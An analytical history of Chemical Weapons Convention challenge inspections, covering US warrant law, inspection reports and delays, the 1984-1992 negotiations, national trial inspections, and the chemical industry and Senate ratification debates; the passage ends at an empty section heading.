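American law could block an inspection that the treaty permits. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, if a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant from a judge by showing probable cause and describing the place and the things it wants to search for. According to Tucker, a site with three unwilling owners would need three warrants. The treaty requires only a "concern" and some supporting information from the accuser, so a request that is good enough for the OPCW might not satisfy an American judge. American law also lets the President refuse an inspection on national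 security grounds, which the treaty does not allow for. Most other countries do not require a magistrate's warrant. Japan fines owners who refuse, and Asada pointed out that this gives inspectors less assurance of getting in than a warrant would.

A second difficulty arises when a member has a military base in a country outside the treaty. The member must do everything necessary to get the inspectors in, but if the host country refuses to admit them, the member need only show that it tried. If both countries are members, neither has that excuse. For example, Cuba could request an inspection of the American base at Guantánamo Bay, and the United States would have to accept it, with Cuba helping the inspectors.

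### The report

The inspectors send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their headquarters. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and can ask the Secretariat to remove secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The final version is due within 30 days and goes to all member states.

The inspectors' report has to describe what they found, how much access they got, and how far that access allowed them to do their job. If the accused state shields too much, every other government will therefore be told. The accused state may also turn away the accuser's observer, but the report will record that it did. Heavy restrictions can also backfire. In one British practice inspection, officials shut an overly inquisitive observer in a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of a cover-up.

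The Council then considers whether the accused state has broken the treaty and whether the accuser has abused its right to request an inspection. In the scenario, the team has had some access to every structure and found no Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, but it leaves with several questions unanswered. D.I.R.E.'s deputy foreign minister calls the request abusive and demands expenses, lost profits and punitive damages from the United States. Article IX says only that if the Council finds abuse, it can consider whether the accuser should bear some of the cost of the inspection. According to Tucker, such a finding takes the Council's usual 28 votes, three fewer than it would have needed to stop the inspection.

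### Does a five-day delay matter?

Asada concluded that a challenge inspection would start almost automatically once a government asked for one. The treaty exempts no type of site and doesn't limit how many inspections a state can request or be required to accept. The inspection itself is much more constrained, because the accused state can delay the inspectors and then restrict what they see.

He estimated a maximum delay of about 120 hours, or five days, by adding the 12 hours' notice to the 108 hours after landing. But 12 hours is the least notice the OPCW can give, so the delay could be longer. In the scenario, the inspectors enter 141 hours, or nearly six days, after the request. D.I.R.E. could have heard about the request from a Council member on the first day. It would not yet have known which site the Americans had in mind, but if it was hiding weapons, it would have known where they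 were.

Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert, argued in 1992 that five days would not be enough to clean up a site that had made chemical weapons. He expected modern instruments to find traces of the agent in the reaction vessels even after extensive cleaning. Asada cited another expert who agreed and one who thought 108 hours seemed rather long, without explaining why. These are opinions, and Asada described no test in which anyone cleaned a plant for five days and then tried to detect what it had made.

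Krepon's argument is also about production, so it offers less reassurance about a site where an army only stores sealed weapons, which need not leave residues. Even at a production site, the inspectors have to reach the right vessel and sample it, and managed access may prevent them. D.I.R.E. did not have to clean the suspicious drums, because it could refuse to have them sampled. The inspectors get another chance in the 50-metre band, where they can start sampling no later than 36 hours after landing. Krepon thought it hard to make chemical weapons without releasing telltale substances into the surroundings.

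For a factory, the limits on access look like a bigger weakness than the five days. How serious they are depends on how small a violation the inspectors need to find. According to Asada, the treaty's negotiators reportedly considered about one tonne of agent to be militarily significant. A terrorist group, or a government supplying one, would need much less.

The workshop's experts did not expect inspectors to find filled shells. They thought a guilty government would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building that contained such shells, because refusing access would do it less political damage than being caught. They hoped at most for a pattern of suspicious details, and they warned that an inspection that found no clear proof should not count as a finding of innocence.

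## How did governments come to accept inspections they could not refuse?

In 1984 the United States proposed inspections that governments could not refuse, and the Soviet Union rejected them. By the summer of 1991 the Soviet Union had accepted the American terms, and the United States was asking for weaker ones. The bargaining, which lasted until the final text of 1992, produced the delays and restrictions that D.I.R.E. exploits in the 2002 scenario.

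### The American proposal of 1984

In the 1970s Western governments wanted compulsory inspections, while the Soviet Union and its allies wanted each state to be mainly responsible for checking its own compliance. The gap had narrowed somewhat by 1984, as Bernauer recounts in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a guide to the talks. In 1979 the two superpowers jointly reported that one state could request an inspection of another, though the Soviet Union held that the other state could refuse. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted regular inspections of the destruction of declared weapons, and in February 1984 it agreed that inspectors could stay at the destruction sites continuously.

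Those inspectors could confirm that a government was destroying the weapons it had declared, but not that it had declared them all. Vice-President George Bush focused on this problem in a speech in Geneva on 18 April 1984, when he presented an American draft treaty. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), Bush called undeclared sites the "most formidable challenge". Chemical shells look like ordinary ones, and a weapons plant looks much like a commercial one. He therefore offered international inspectors an "open invitation" to inspect all American military sites, and all other sites the government owned or controlled, at short notice if other states did the same.

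Bush acknowledged that every government has secrets and that this kind of openness "would come at a price", but he said the United States was willing to pay it. He added that the offer went far beyond what his country would have done a few years earlier.

Under the draft, a panel of five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union as permanent members, would first decide whether an accusation should lead to an inspection. A separate article covered private sites and let a government refuse to have them inspected. Bernauer explains that the drafters had the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches in mind.

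### The Soviet objection

The Soviet ambassador, Viktor Issraelyan, spoke directly after Bush. He promised to study the draft but spent most of his speech on nuclear arms and the lack of trust between the two countries. He also said that Moscow already favoured a range of checks, including challenge inspections, although at that time Moscow meant inspections that a state could refuse.

A Soviet pamphlet from later that year, *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, set out the objection in full. Inspectors could have demanded to see any Soviet factory because the state owned them all, while most American factories were privately owned and would have been exempt. An American journalist had raised this at a press conference in Washington the day after Bush's speech, asking about a privately owned chemical company. The pamphlet reports that the State Department's spokesman gave no coherent answer. It also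 objects that inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It puts the required notice at only 24 hours, whereas Bernauer puts it at 48.

By July, Issraelyan was saying that the American draft had created "major and hopeless tangles" and that a treaty might be further away than before, according to the newspaper report *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*. American officials suspected that Moscow was stalling because progress might help President Ronald Reagan win re-election that November.

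The Soviet Union had a point about ownership, whatever its motives, and the United States conceded part of it. In April 1986 the United States widened its draft to cover any site, private or public, that supplied goods or services to its country's government. Soviet negotiators still wanted the draft to cover every private plant, as well as the plants that American companies owned abroad.

### Moscow accepts

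In 1986 Britain offered a compromise. A state would have to receive the inspectors, but in exceptional cases it could propose an alternative to full access, such as letting them observe a building from outside or take samples around it. The proposal did not settle who would decide if the accuser rejected the alternative. Bernauer nevertheless credits it with preparing the way for the Soviet change of position.

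That change came in steps. In February 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to compulsory challenge inspections of declared sites and of places where chemical weapons had reportedly been used. In March it admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons. In August its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced that it would accept challenge inspections at short notice with no right of refusal. It later said it could also accept the American version, under which inspectors could go anywhere within 48 hours and the accused state could not offer them alternatives. That version was stricter than Britain's proposal.

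At the start of 1987 the Soviet government refused even to confirm that it owned chemical weapons. That October it showed standard chemical munitions, and equipment for destroying them, to about 130 representatives of 51 states at its chemical weapons base at Shikhany, though some critics said the display was incomplete.

### Had Washington expected a refusal?

Moscow had suspected from the start that the American offer was not serious. The 1984 pamphlet claimed that Washington wanted the talks to fail so that it could ask Congress for money to build binary weapons, in which two less toxic ingredients combine to form a nerve agent. Bush had indeed told the Conference that the United States was preparing to make modern chemical weapons if there was no treaty. But the pamphlet was propaganda, and these preparations do not show that Washington wanted the talks to fail.

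The evidence from the American side is better. After the Soviets changed their position, Burck wrote in *Recent Progress Toward Chemical Disarmament* that some administration officials had championed terms "in full confidence" that the Soviets would refuse them. Outsiders had also seen the risk of a refusal. In July 1984, The Christian Science Monitor reported that critics were warning the open invitation could reduce or even destroy the chances of a treaty.

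American officials also reacted as if acceptance had caught them unprepared. The month after Shevardnadze's offer, Time quoted Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association as saying that nobody had thought seriously about what would happen if the Soviets used such rights to inspect American sites. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Both seem to have been talking mainly about the treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles, which the two countries were negotiating at the same time. In those talks, too, the Soviets accepted an American proposal for inspections at any time and place, "to the Americans' surprise", according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

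The secret directive behind Bush's speech suggests that at least some people in the White House took the prospect of real inspections seriously. The directive, *US Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons*, told officials to work out how to protect sensitive sites "in the face of possible challenge inspections on short notice". They would have had little reason to do so if everyone had been certain that Moscow would refuse. The directive said that the inspections were meant to deter cheating, and it did not predict how Moscow would respond. It also ordered the government to keep modernizing its chemical weapons, but a negotiator might have wanted that whether or not the offer was sincere.

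A record of what Reagan's advisers said to each other would be more useful. The National Security Council was due to review the draft on 29 March 1984, but the notice of the meeting, *Memo to Donald Gregg from Robert M. Kimmitt* (1984), gives little more than the time, place and subject. On the present evidence, some officials probably expected a refusal, and the government probably had not thought through what acceptance would mean. The evidence gives much less support to the claim that the United States made the proposal in order to have it refused.

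### What the trial inspections taught

While American officials reviewed their policy, other governments tried out inspections on their own bases. Britain had run six practice challenge inspections by late 1990, including some at nuclear weapons sites. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990), written by a technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, describes what the government learned from them.

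The early trials went badly because the hosts argued over every room. When inspectors argued their way into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded to see more. The British therefore started letting inspectors choose a sample of places to see. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let them pick a fifth of the bunkers in a high-security area. Some of the bunkers they picked contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited outside while staff covered the most revealing features, and everyone who went in or out was checked to make sure they were not removing anything.

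The second site designed and made components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided its most sensitive building into about forty zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the walls, and let the inspectors enter up to eight of them (20 per cent). The hosts covered sensitive objects with sheets, but only objects too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. They divided some zones further and offered the inspectors another choice. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper the team could not work out what the building was for or how much material it handled.

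Cooper believed that this free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of the zones, because the hosts could not have predicted which ones the inspectors would pick. That conclusion is too strong because, as with the laboratory rooms at Chamberlain, the inspectors would probably have missed weapons hidden in a single zone. The hosts in these exercises had no chemical weapons to hide, so the trials showed more about protecting secrets than about detecting cheating.

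But the main obstacle to agreement was the need to protect secrets, and the trials convinced the British government that it could do so during inspections. In 1990 a British minister told the Conference on Disarmament that the United Kingdom had no site to which it could not grant access under the treaty. That access could be limited to eight zones out of forty, with sheets over the equipment. Johan Molander, the deputy head of Sweden's delegation, wrote in the same bulletin as Cooper's article that other Western and East European governments seemed to agree with Britain, including those of France and the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons.

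Cooper concluded that hosts should decide, before inspectors arrive, the smallest part of each missile, aircraft or room that they must hide. They can offer less access at first, then allow more until they reach that limit. He also advised them to be helpful, partly because satisfied inspectors leave sooner and have less time to learn anything.

France carried out its first practice challenge inspection in June 1990, at an army ammunition depot that it described as not particularly sensitive, and concluded that it needed to do more. Poland and the Soviet Union went further on 17 and 18 April 1991, when Polish inspectors visited two Soviet depots in Poland. This trial was also a real check of Moscow's statement that it kept no chemical weapons abroad.

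Poland chose both sites. One stored artillery ammunition, and the other stored equipment for protection against chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and First Plenary Meeting* (1991), the Poles made their request 16 hours before they arrived at the point of entry, and they entered the first depot within two hours of arriving. The Soviet hosts showed them everything they asked to see. The Poles found no chemical weapons or traces of any.

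The inspection was much faster than the final treaty requires, but both governments had agreed to it in advance, and depots of ammunition and protective gear were probably not the Soviet army's most secret sites. It showed that an army could admit inspectors quickly when it wanted to cooperate, but not how the same army would behave if it had something to hide.

Other trials included governments that doubted the whole idea. *Confidential Conference Notes* (1991) record that in May 1991 Australia's ambassador told a private meeting of a plan for inspectors from Argentina, Egypt, Iran and Pakistan to visit an airbase near Frankfurt. The inspectors would learn how much they could find out at a Western base, and so how much foreigners might find out at one of theirs.

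### Objections from China and developing countries

Several governments could stay quiet about challenge inspections while the Soviet Union was blocking them. After 1987, China, India, Argentina, Brazil and others began to voice their doubts. They gave few detailed reasons. Bernauer suggests that their armed forces or industries may have been worried, and that some governments feared a hostile neighbour might misuse the right to request inspections.

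According to Molander, developing countries in the non-aligned group were more willing to accept inspections without a right of refusal than other delegations had expected. But they would accept them only if the new international organization, rather than an observer from the accusing government, ran the inspections and judged the results. Many Western and Soviet-bloc governments thought the accuser should decide whether it was satisfied. India objected that the two governments might then agree, for political reasons, to overlook a violation that threatened everyone else.

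China wanted much tighter limits, with inspections allowed only at places "relevant" to the treaty and only after an international body, presumably the Executive Council, had approved the request. Molander argued that this would defeat the purpose. A political body would take so long to decide that the accused state could clear the site. The Council would also have no independent information to judge whether a site was relevant, so its members would vote on political grounds, which would put unpopular countries at a disadvantage. No other government supported the substance of the Chinese proposal.

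Negotiators also tried to make the process sound less hostile. In August 1990 they agreed to replace the term "challenge inspection" with "inspection on request", but the final treaty went back to the older term.

Britain and West Germany also tried to reduce the hostility by proposing inspections that did not accuse anyone. Under the draft treaty at the time, many plants that could have made chemical weapons did not have to be declared or routinely inspected. Inspectors could enter them only through a challenge inspection, which implied an accusation. In 1989 Britain proposed "ad hoc" inspections, which a government could request up to a fixed quota. In West Germany's version, the international inspectorate would choose the plants at random.

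Most Western and East European governments wanted a system of this kind but could not agree on one. Many developing countries, with China's support, refused even to discuss the substance. Pakistan said in August 1990 that such a system would give the inspectorate "the right to initiate disguised challenge inspections". A government could also have used Britain's version to visit a plant it suspected while claiming the visit was routine.

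Molander doubted that this explained all of the resistance. The draft's routine inspections covered mainly plants that handled Schedule 2 chemicals, and few developing countries had any. Ad hoc inspections would have reached many more of their factories and cost more. He also thought some governments were retaliating. For years they had asked for help with protection against chemical attack and for fewer barriers to trade in chemicals, and Western delegations had largely ignored them. The rejection of Britain's proposal is therefore weak evidence of what these governments would have accepted in exchange for concessions elsewhere.

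### The American retreat

By 1990 the United States had joined China in holding up an agreement on challenge inspections. Throughout that year's session, the American delegation had no firm instructions on them. It told other governments that Washington was still reviewing its policy and had to consider similar inspections under other arms treaties. Western diplomats began to fear that the United States would end up demanding a right of refusal. In Molander's words, it seemed to be "coming round to not taking yes for an answer". Many took the British minister's statement about open access as a message to Washington.

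The delay continued into 1991. That May, the Australian ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, called challenge inspections a Western problem caused by American reluctance to stick to the 1984 proposal. He expected the Western governments to agree on a text within two weeks, but they took more than two months. Also in May, the United States gave up its claimed right to retaliate with chemical weapons, even as it hardened its position on inspectors.

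On 15 July 1991 the United States, Australia, Britain and Japan submitted a joint paper on inspecting undeclared sites. CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, describes it as a radical departure. Under the proposal, the accused state would have had the final say over the site's perimeter, and inspectors would have had to wait much longer after a challenge than under earlier proposals. Britain had long argued for more searching inspections, and its government later described the paper to Parliament as "US proposals", although Britain had co-sponsored it.

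Unnamed sources in the US Defense Department reportedly said they were worried about stealth aircraft and other secret projects. *Newsweek* explained that manufacturers made the aircraft's skin from graphite cloth and special hardening chemicals, so an inspector who analysed vapour near a plant might learn the recipe. A diplomat in Geneva told the *New York Times* that senators who voted billions for such projects wanted to know that the projects would be safe. These press reports rely on anonymous sources, but they fit with Washington's earlier worry about Soviet inspectors in missile plants.

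Commentators also reported that the United States had not yet run a practice challenge inspection with managed access at any of its most secret sites. Britain had done so inside its nuclear weapons complex and was confident afterward. The trials may not fully explain the difference in confidence, since a government that already liked the idea was more likely to test it. But the Americans predicted serious leaks without having tried the methods Britain had developed to prevent them.

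Critics in the United States attacked the proposal harshly. Martin Lancaster, a congressman who observed the talks, estimated that it would make the treaty "no better than 10 or 15 percent" verifiable, though the figure is better read as his judgment than as a measurement. Others said the proposal would open loopholes large enough to make much of the agreed system of routine inspections worthless. A *New York Times* editorial pointed out that President Bush was backing away from inspections that states could not refuse while the United Nations was pressing Iraq to open all its chemical weapons sites.

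Poland, which had just reported on its trial at the Soviet depots, was less hostile and called the joint paper a good basis for further work. France responded to the paper with amendments to make inspections stricter again and restore some of what Washington had originally asked for. The other Western governments reportedly supported the amendments, as did the Soviet Union, four years after Shevardnadze's offer.

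### The settlement of 1992

A German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, led the final negotiations. He circulated a complete draft treaty on 18 May 1992 and revised it in June and August, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). Twelve developing countries, among them China, India, Iran and Pakistan, submitted a joint paper on challenge inspections in early June, and in July fourteen developing countries proposed amendments to the draft as a whole. Egypt, Iran and Pakistan recorded separate statements in late August. The Conference adopted the text less than two weeks later.

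The outcome covers more places than the 1984 draft did but gives inspectors less freedom once they arrive.

| | American draft, 1984 | Final text, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites a state must open | Military sites and others its government owns or controls | Any site |
| Political control over requests | Five states decide whether to inspect | Inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop it |
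| Warning before inspectors enter | 48 hours (24 in the Soviet account) | At least 12 hours before they land, then up to 108 more |
| Access inside | No alternatives to access | Managed access |

The United States got most of the protection it had wanted in 1991. Its secret programmes have days to prepare for inspectors, and it can restrict the analysis of samples to chemicals that matter to the treaty, so the results would not reveal the formula for a stealth coating. An accused state also makes the final decision on the perimeter, but can only widen it. In return, the United States lost the exemption for private American companies and its guaranteed seat on the body that screens requests.

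By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia had inherited its position. The state industry that Moscow had tried to shield in 1984 was now open to challenge inspections, but so was American private industry, which answered Moscow's original complaint. Russia also gained delays and managed access, which the Soviet government had been willing to forgo in 1987.

China failed to limit inspections to "relevant" sites or to require the Council's approval in advance. But China and the developing countries got most of what the non-aligned group had asked for in 1990. The organization's own staff run the inspection, and the Council considers the result. In exchange, these countries gave up the power to refuse inspectors entry to their territory.

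The treaty adopted Britain's methods for protecting secret sites, though Britain had to accept longer delays than it had once wanted. Britain did not get ad hoc inspections at a government's request, but the treaty opened many of the plants that had worried it to routine inspection, including those that make unlisted organic chemicals. The inspectorate picks these plants at random, much as West Germany had suggested.

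## Why did chemical companies and the US Senate consent, and on what terms?

The largest chemical companies in the United States, Western Europe and Japan campaigned for a treaty that would allow foreign inspectors into their plants. The US Senate was harder to persuade. It consented in April 1997, five days before the Convention took effect, and Congress then passed a law with exemptions that are not in the treaty.

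### Why the companies lobbied for inspections

During the First World War, part of the American chemical industry made poison gas, and it later lobbied successfully against ratifying the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, by which time the industry had changed its mind. The Office of Technology Assessment (1993), an agency that advised Congress, explained in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry* that public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam had convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their reputation.

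The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban in 1978. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They expected good publicity if they supported a ban and very bad publicity if they opposed one. They also wanted to help shape the treaty, because diplomats might otherwise write one they disliked.

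Chemical companies gained a good deal of influence over the negotiations. Executives from ten large companies met regularly with American officials. In September 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, where diplomats talked with representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production. Industry associations then set up a forum that advised the negotiators in Geneva. The Office of Technology Assessment credits the industry with helping to shape the inspection procedures for commercial plants and with suggestions that led to the treaty's annex on confidential information.

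On one point, the chemical companies were willing to open more sites to inspection than the US government was. In June 1991 the American chemical industry association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. The draft convention then focused on plants that handled dual-use chemicals, which were mostly in Western countries, so a wider system would put more of the burden on competitors elsewhere. It would also make it harder to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory. The US government liked the idea at first, then worried that it would expose sensitive military facilities and argued for a narrower version.

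Trial inspections gave companies and senators some idea of what they were accepting. By 1993 governments had run more than 200, seven of them American. The first American trial took place in February 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia that made a chemical that could be used to make nerve agents. The company reported spending about 100 working hours and $10,000 on preparation. Industry representatives doubted that this was a reliable guide, because real inspections would involve foreigners and probably different procedures. For large sites with defence secrets, the Pentagon estimated $200,000 to $500,000 per inspection, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought might be too high.

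### What staying out would have cost

The treaty restricts trade with countries that do not join. Members may exchange Schedule 1 chemicals only with one another. For the first three years, they could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members that certified a permitted use, but the treaty banned those sales after April 2000. Members can still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members that provide a certificate.

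The United States had insisted on trade penalties to pressure governments that refused to join the treaty. If the Senate rejected it, those penalties would apply to American companies. The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention warned in a fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, that $600 million a year in sales was at risk.

That figure came from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had trouble defending it. In 1996 the association described the $600 million as exports, but in March 1997 it said that at most $227 million in exports was at risk. Its president, Fred Webber, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 April 1997 that the right figure was $500 million to $600 million in exports and imports combined. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, replied that more than half of the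 new figure was a single pesticide, amiton, sold mostly to countries that had not ratified the treaty either. Those countries could have gone on buying it. Webber did not have the numbers and promised an analysis, but it was not available when the hearing record went to print.

The Republican Policy Committee's *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a briefing paper for senators, calculated that $227 million was 0.38 per cent of American chemical exports. Even $600 million would have been about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports. Some makers of Schedule 2 chemicals might have suffered badly, but the threat of lost trade does not explain well why the industry as a whole supported the convention. The association had also backed a ban since 1978, long before it produced these estimates.

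Companies also hoped the treaty would lead the United States to relax its restrictions on exporting many chemicals and chemical equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that doing so for countries that obeyed the treaty would give the industry a strong incentive to support it. By 1997 this hope had become a political liability. Critics accused the companies of wanting to sell dangerous chemicals to hostile governments, a charge Webber called shameful. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, assured senators that the treaty would not oblige the United States to loosen its controls on exports to Iran or Libya, even if they joined.

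### Would inspectors steal trade secrets?

Companies worried most about trade secrets. Anyone can look up how to make most bulk chemicals, so a manufacturer's advantage often lies in a slightly better catalyst, temperature or sequence of steps. An inspector might read the temperature from an instrument panel or a supplier's name from a label. Residue on a valve could reveal other products made with the same equipment.

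The US government tested this danger at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, in September 1990. The inspection team included a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant and whose job was to spy on it. By looking around and reading records, he learned enough to save a competitor significant development time and money. But he spent two and a half days on this, with no inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team, so the Office of Technology Assessment considered the result a worst case.

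Its own judgement was that inspections "may only marginally increase" the threat of industrial espionage. A company that wanted a rival's secret would have to get a dishonest inspector onto the one team that visited the right plant, and the inspector would have to know what to look for. Bribing one of the rival's employees would almost certainly be easier. Companies could also keep the records for treaty chemicals separate from their other records.

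The agency had little data to support this comparison. It cited a 1992 survey on the theft of business secrets, sent to 5,000 American companies. Only 246 replied, 11 of them in the chemical industry. Eight of the 11 reported attempted thefts, and current or former employees were involved in 37 per cent of the incidents. Companies that had been robbed were probably more likely to reply. Still, the survey suggests that spies could already steal companies' secrets without international inspections.

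GAO's *Arms Control* (2000), testimony by Congress's audit office, found that the first seven American companies inspected were generally able to protect their proprietary information. But seven is a small sample, and a company may not discover a theft until a competitor starts selling the same product more cheaply.

### Small firms

The large companies already had staff for this kind of work. One manufacturer with about 50,000 employees had some 1,700 who spent most of their time supplying environmental and statistical data to regulators. By contrast, the roughly 230 American companies that specialised in making chemicals to order generally had fewer than 100 employees each. They often could not predict a year's production, so they would have to amend their declarations more frequently than the large companies. A small firm might also depend on a single secret process, and revealing it could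 ruin the firm.

Many small firms had not heard of the treaty. In early 1993 the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars about it in five cities, and 110 took part. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that reporting would add only slightly to larger firms' paperwork but would burden smaller firms proportionately more.

Opponents of the treaty built much of their case on this difference. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who had also run a drug company, told senators that big companies could cope with the rules much better than small ones, and that regulation could even help them by keeping small competitors out of the market. His argument suggested that the industry might have supported the treaty to limit competition, but nobody at the hearing produced evidence of this motive.

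Supporters replied that small businesses also backed the treaty. *Business backs the CWC*, another sheet from the White House working group, quoted an endorsement from the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 members were typically small. It also quoted an official of the National Federation of Independent Business, who denied that the federation opposed the treaty and said its members would not be affected.

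### 2,000 companies or 8,000?

President Bill Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on 23 November 1993 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Executive Report 104-33*). The following June, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, published an attack on it, *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Bad Deal for America* (Rebarber 1994). The chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee at the time hoped for a vote by mid-July 1994, but it took almost three more years.

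In April 1997 the two sides still disagreed about how many companies the treaty would affect. The Clinton administration said about 2,000. *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (National Center for Public Policy Research, 1997) put the number as high as 8,000, as did the magazine publisher Steve Forbes, the lead witness against the treaty at the April hearing.

Estimates had fallen substantially since 1993. The later figures below come from Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, who supported the treaty.

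| Type of chemical | American plants covered, 1993 estimate | American plants or companies covered, 1997 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | A few | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 200 to 300 | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3 | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Unscheduled organic | At least 10,000 | Up to 1,800 |

Exemptions probably explain part of the fall. In 1993 it was unclear whether the rules covered polymers, the large molecules in plastics and synthetic fibres. By 1997 negotiators had tentatively agreed to exempt plants that made only polymers, along with breweries and other plants that made chemicals by biological processes. Forbes still listed plastics, textiles and brewing among the affected industries. Biden accused opponents of using old numbers, and the supporters' figure looks better on this point. But member states were not due to approve some of the exemptions until 6 May, after the Senate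 had voted.

About 1,800 of the 2,000 companies would only have to fill in a short form. Reinsch showed the committee the three-page form, which asked for the plant's location and a rough range of its production, without naming any chemical. Another 140 or so companies handled scheduled chemicals and would have to report in more detail. The Commerce Department expected inspectors to visit about 40 American commercial sites a year.

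Supporters sometimes understated the burden. Webber said that only about 200 facilities had to accept both reporting and inspections, but this left out the plants making unscheduled chemicals. He and Reinsch acknowledged under questioning that inspectors could visit those plants too after the first three years.

Individual companies' positions were also mixed. Kathleen Bailey, a weapons laboratory researcher who opposed the treaty, read out a letter of concern from the president of Sterling Chemicals, but another Sterling executive had signed the association's endorsement the day before. Biden said that a pipe company whose owner had testified against the treaty would not be inspected at all. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical had a stronger complaint. He feared that a visitor could copy his process by seeing the production line's layout and operating temperatures, though the paperwork did not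 trouble him much. Reinsch said the Commerce Department would ask the company what it wanted to hide, then negotiate an agreement that kept inspectors away from it.

Helms also quoted Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who led the association's work on the treaty, as saying in 1989 that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber answered that the negotiators had since fixed the problem and that Carpenter now strongly supported the result. The 1989 statement suggests that at least some companies were ready to accept real losses before they won the protections in the final text.

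### Searches without a warrant

Forbes quoted three former defence secretaries who had written that the treaty would require searches "without either warrants or probable cause". The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as individuals, but the treaty's clause on constitutional obligations covers challenge inspections and not most routine ones. Routine inspections are milder, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that this omission made them somewhat harder to reconcile with the Constitution.

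Most companies would consent. For those that refused, lawyers suggested two solutions. One relied on Supreme Court rulings that let inspectors enter some heavily regulated businesses without a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), for example, the Court approved warrantless safety inspections of mines, partly because the law required them at regular intervals. Edward Tanzman, a legal scholar at Argonne National Laboratory, doubted that the chemical industry met this standard. He suggested that American officials could regularly inspect declared plants, so that owners would have less reason to expect privacy when international inspectors came. His plan would have required thousands of domestic inspections to make a much smaller number of international ones lawful.

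The simpler solution was an administrative warrant. To get one, officials only have to show a judge that they chose the site under a general, neutral plan, and they don't need to suspect its owner of anything. Tanzman worried that courts might find even this too much of a formality, since inspectors chose sites partly by how easily someone could misuse them.

A challenge inspection targets a particular site that the accuser suspects, so a neutral plan could not justify it. The inspection would require a criminal warrant based on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Biden and Reinsch promised that the government would get a warrant whenever an owner refused entry.

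Forbes had anticipated this answer. He argued that if the United States turned inspectors away for lack of a warrant, other countries would cite the precedent to keep inspectors out, and that if it let them in without one, it would violate its own Constitution. The Republican Policy Committee made a similar point about Iran, whose courts could presumably interpret Iran's constitution in favour of its citizens.

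The promise of warrants addressed the fear that Americans would lose their rights, but not the worry about precedent. The opponents' objections also conflicted with each other. Bailey complained that an accuser's evidence could be too thin to show probable cause, but in that case an American owner could keep the inspectors out. Weaker evidence therefore gave the owner more legal protection and made the treaty less effective in the United States.

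Critics also invoked the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation. Robert Bork, a conservative former judge, wrote that collecting samples and data might be such a taking, and that foreign inspectors would go unpunished if they stole secrets. Webber replied that inspectors faced personal liability. The Director-General can lift a dishonest inspector's immunity, but the Office of Technology Assessment had noted that this has little effect unless the inspector is in a country willing to prosecute.

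### The sovereignty argument

Some opponents objected to giving an international body such powers over Americans at all. The National Center for Public Policy Research complained that a "UN-style international inspection bureaucracy" could inspect any site in the United States on demand. Forbes said the treaty was one of several international agreements that intruded on American sovereignty. The Republican Policy Committee objected specifically that the OPCW would choose the sites for routine inspections and the members of each team, and that the United States could not stop a challenge inspection on its own.

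Supporters answered that Washington could reject individual inspectors in advance, send officials with the others and use managed access to limit what they saw. These protections were real, but none let the United States refuse an inspection altogether. The supporters' better argument was that Americans would get something in return. The chemical association's board told the Senate majority leader that the treaty required other nations to do what the United States was already doing, since Congress had voted in 1985 to end production and begin destroying the stockpile.

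Bailey's strongest example concerned military secrets. In a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant, analysts identified the propellant's ingredients and much about the production process, all of it classified, from samples collected outside the building. Reinsch replied that officials would manage the inspectors' access and had developed procedures for their instruments. Bailey said an inspector could still collect a sample secretly, perhaps with a device disguised as a pen, and have it analysed elsewhere.

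### What the Senate demanded

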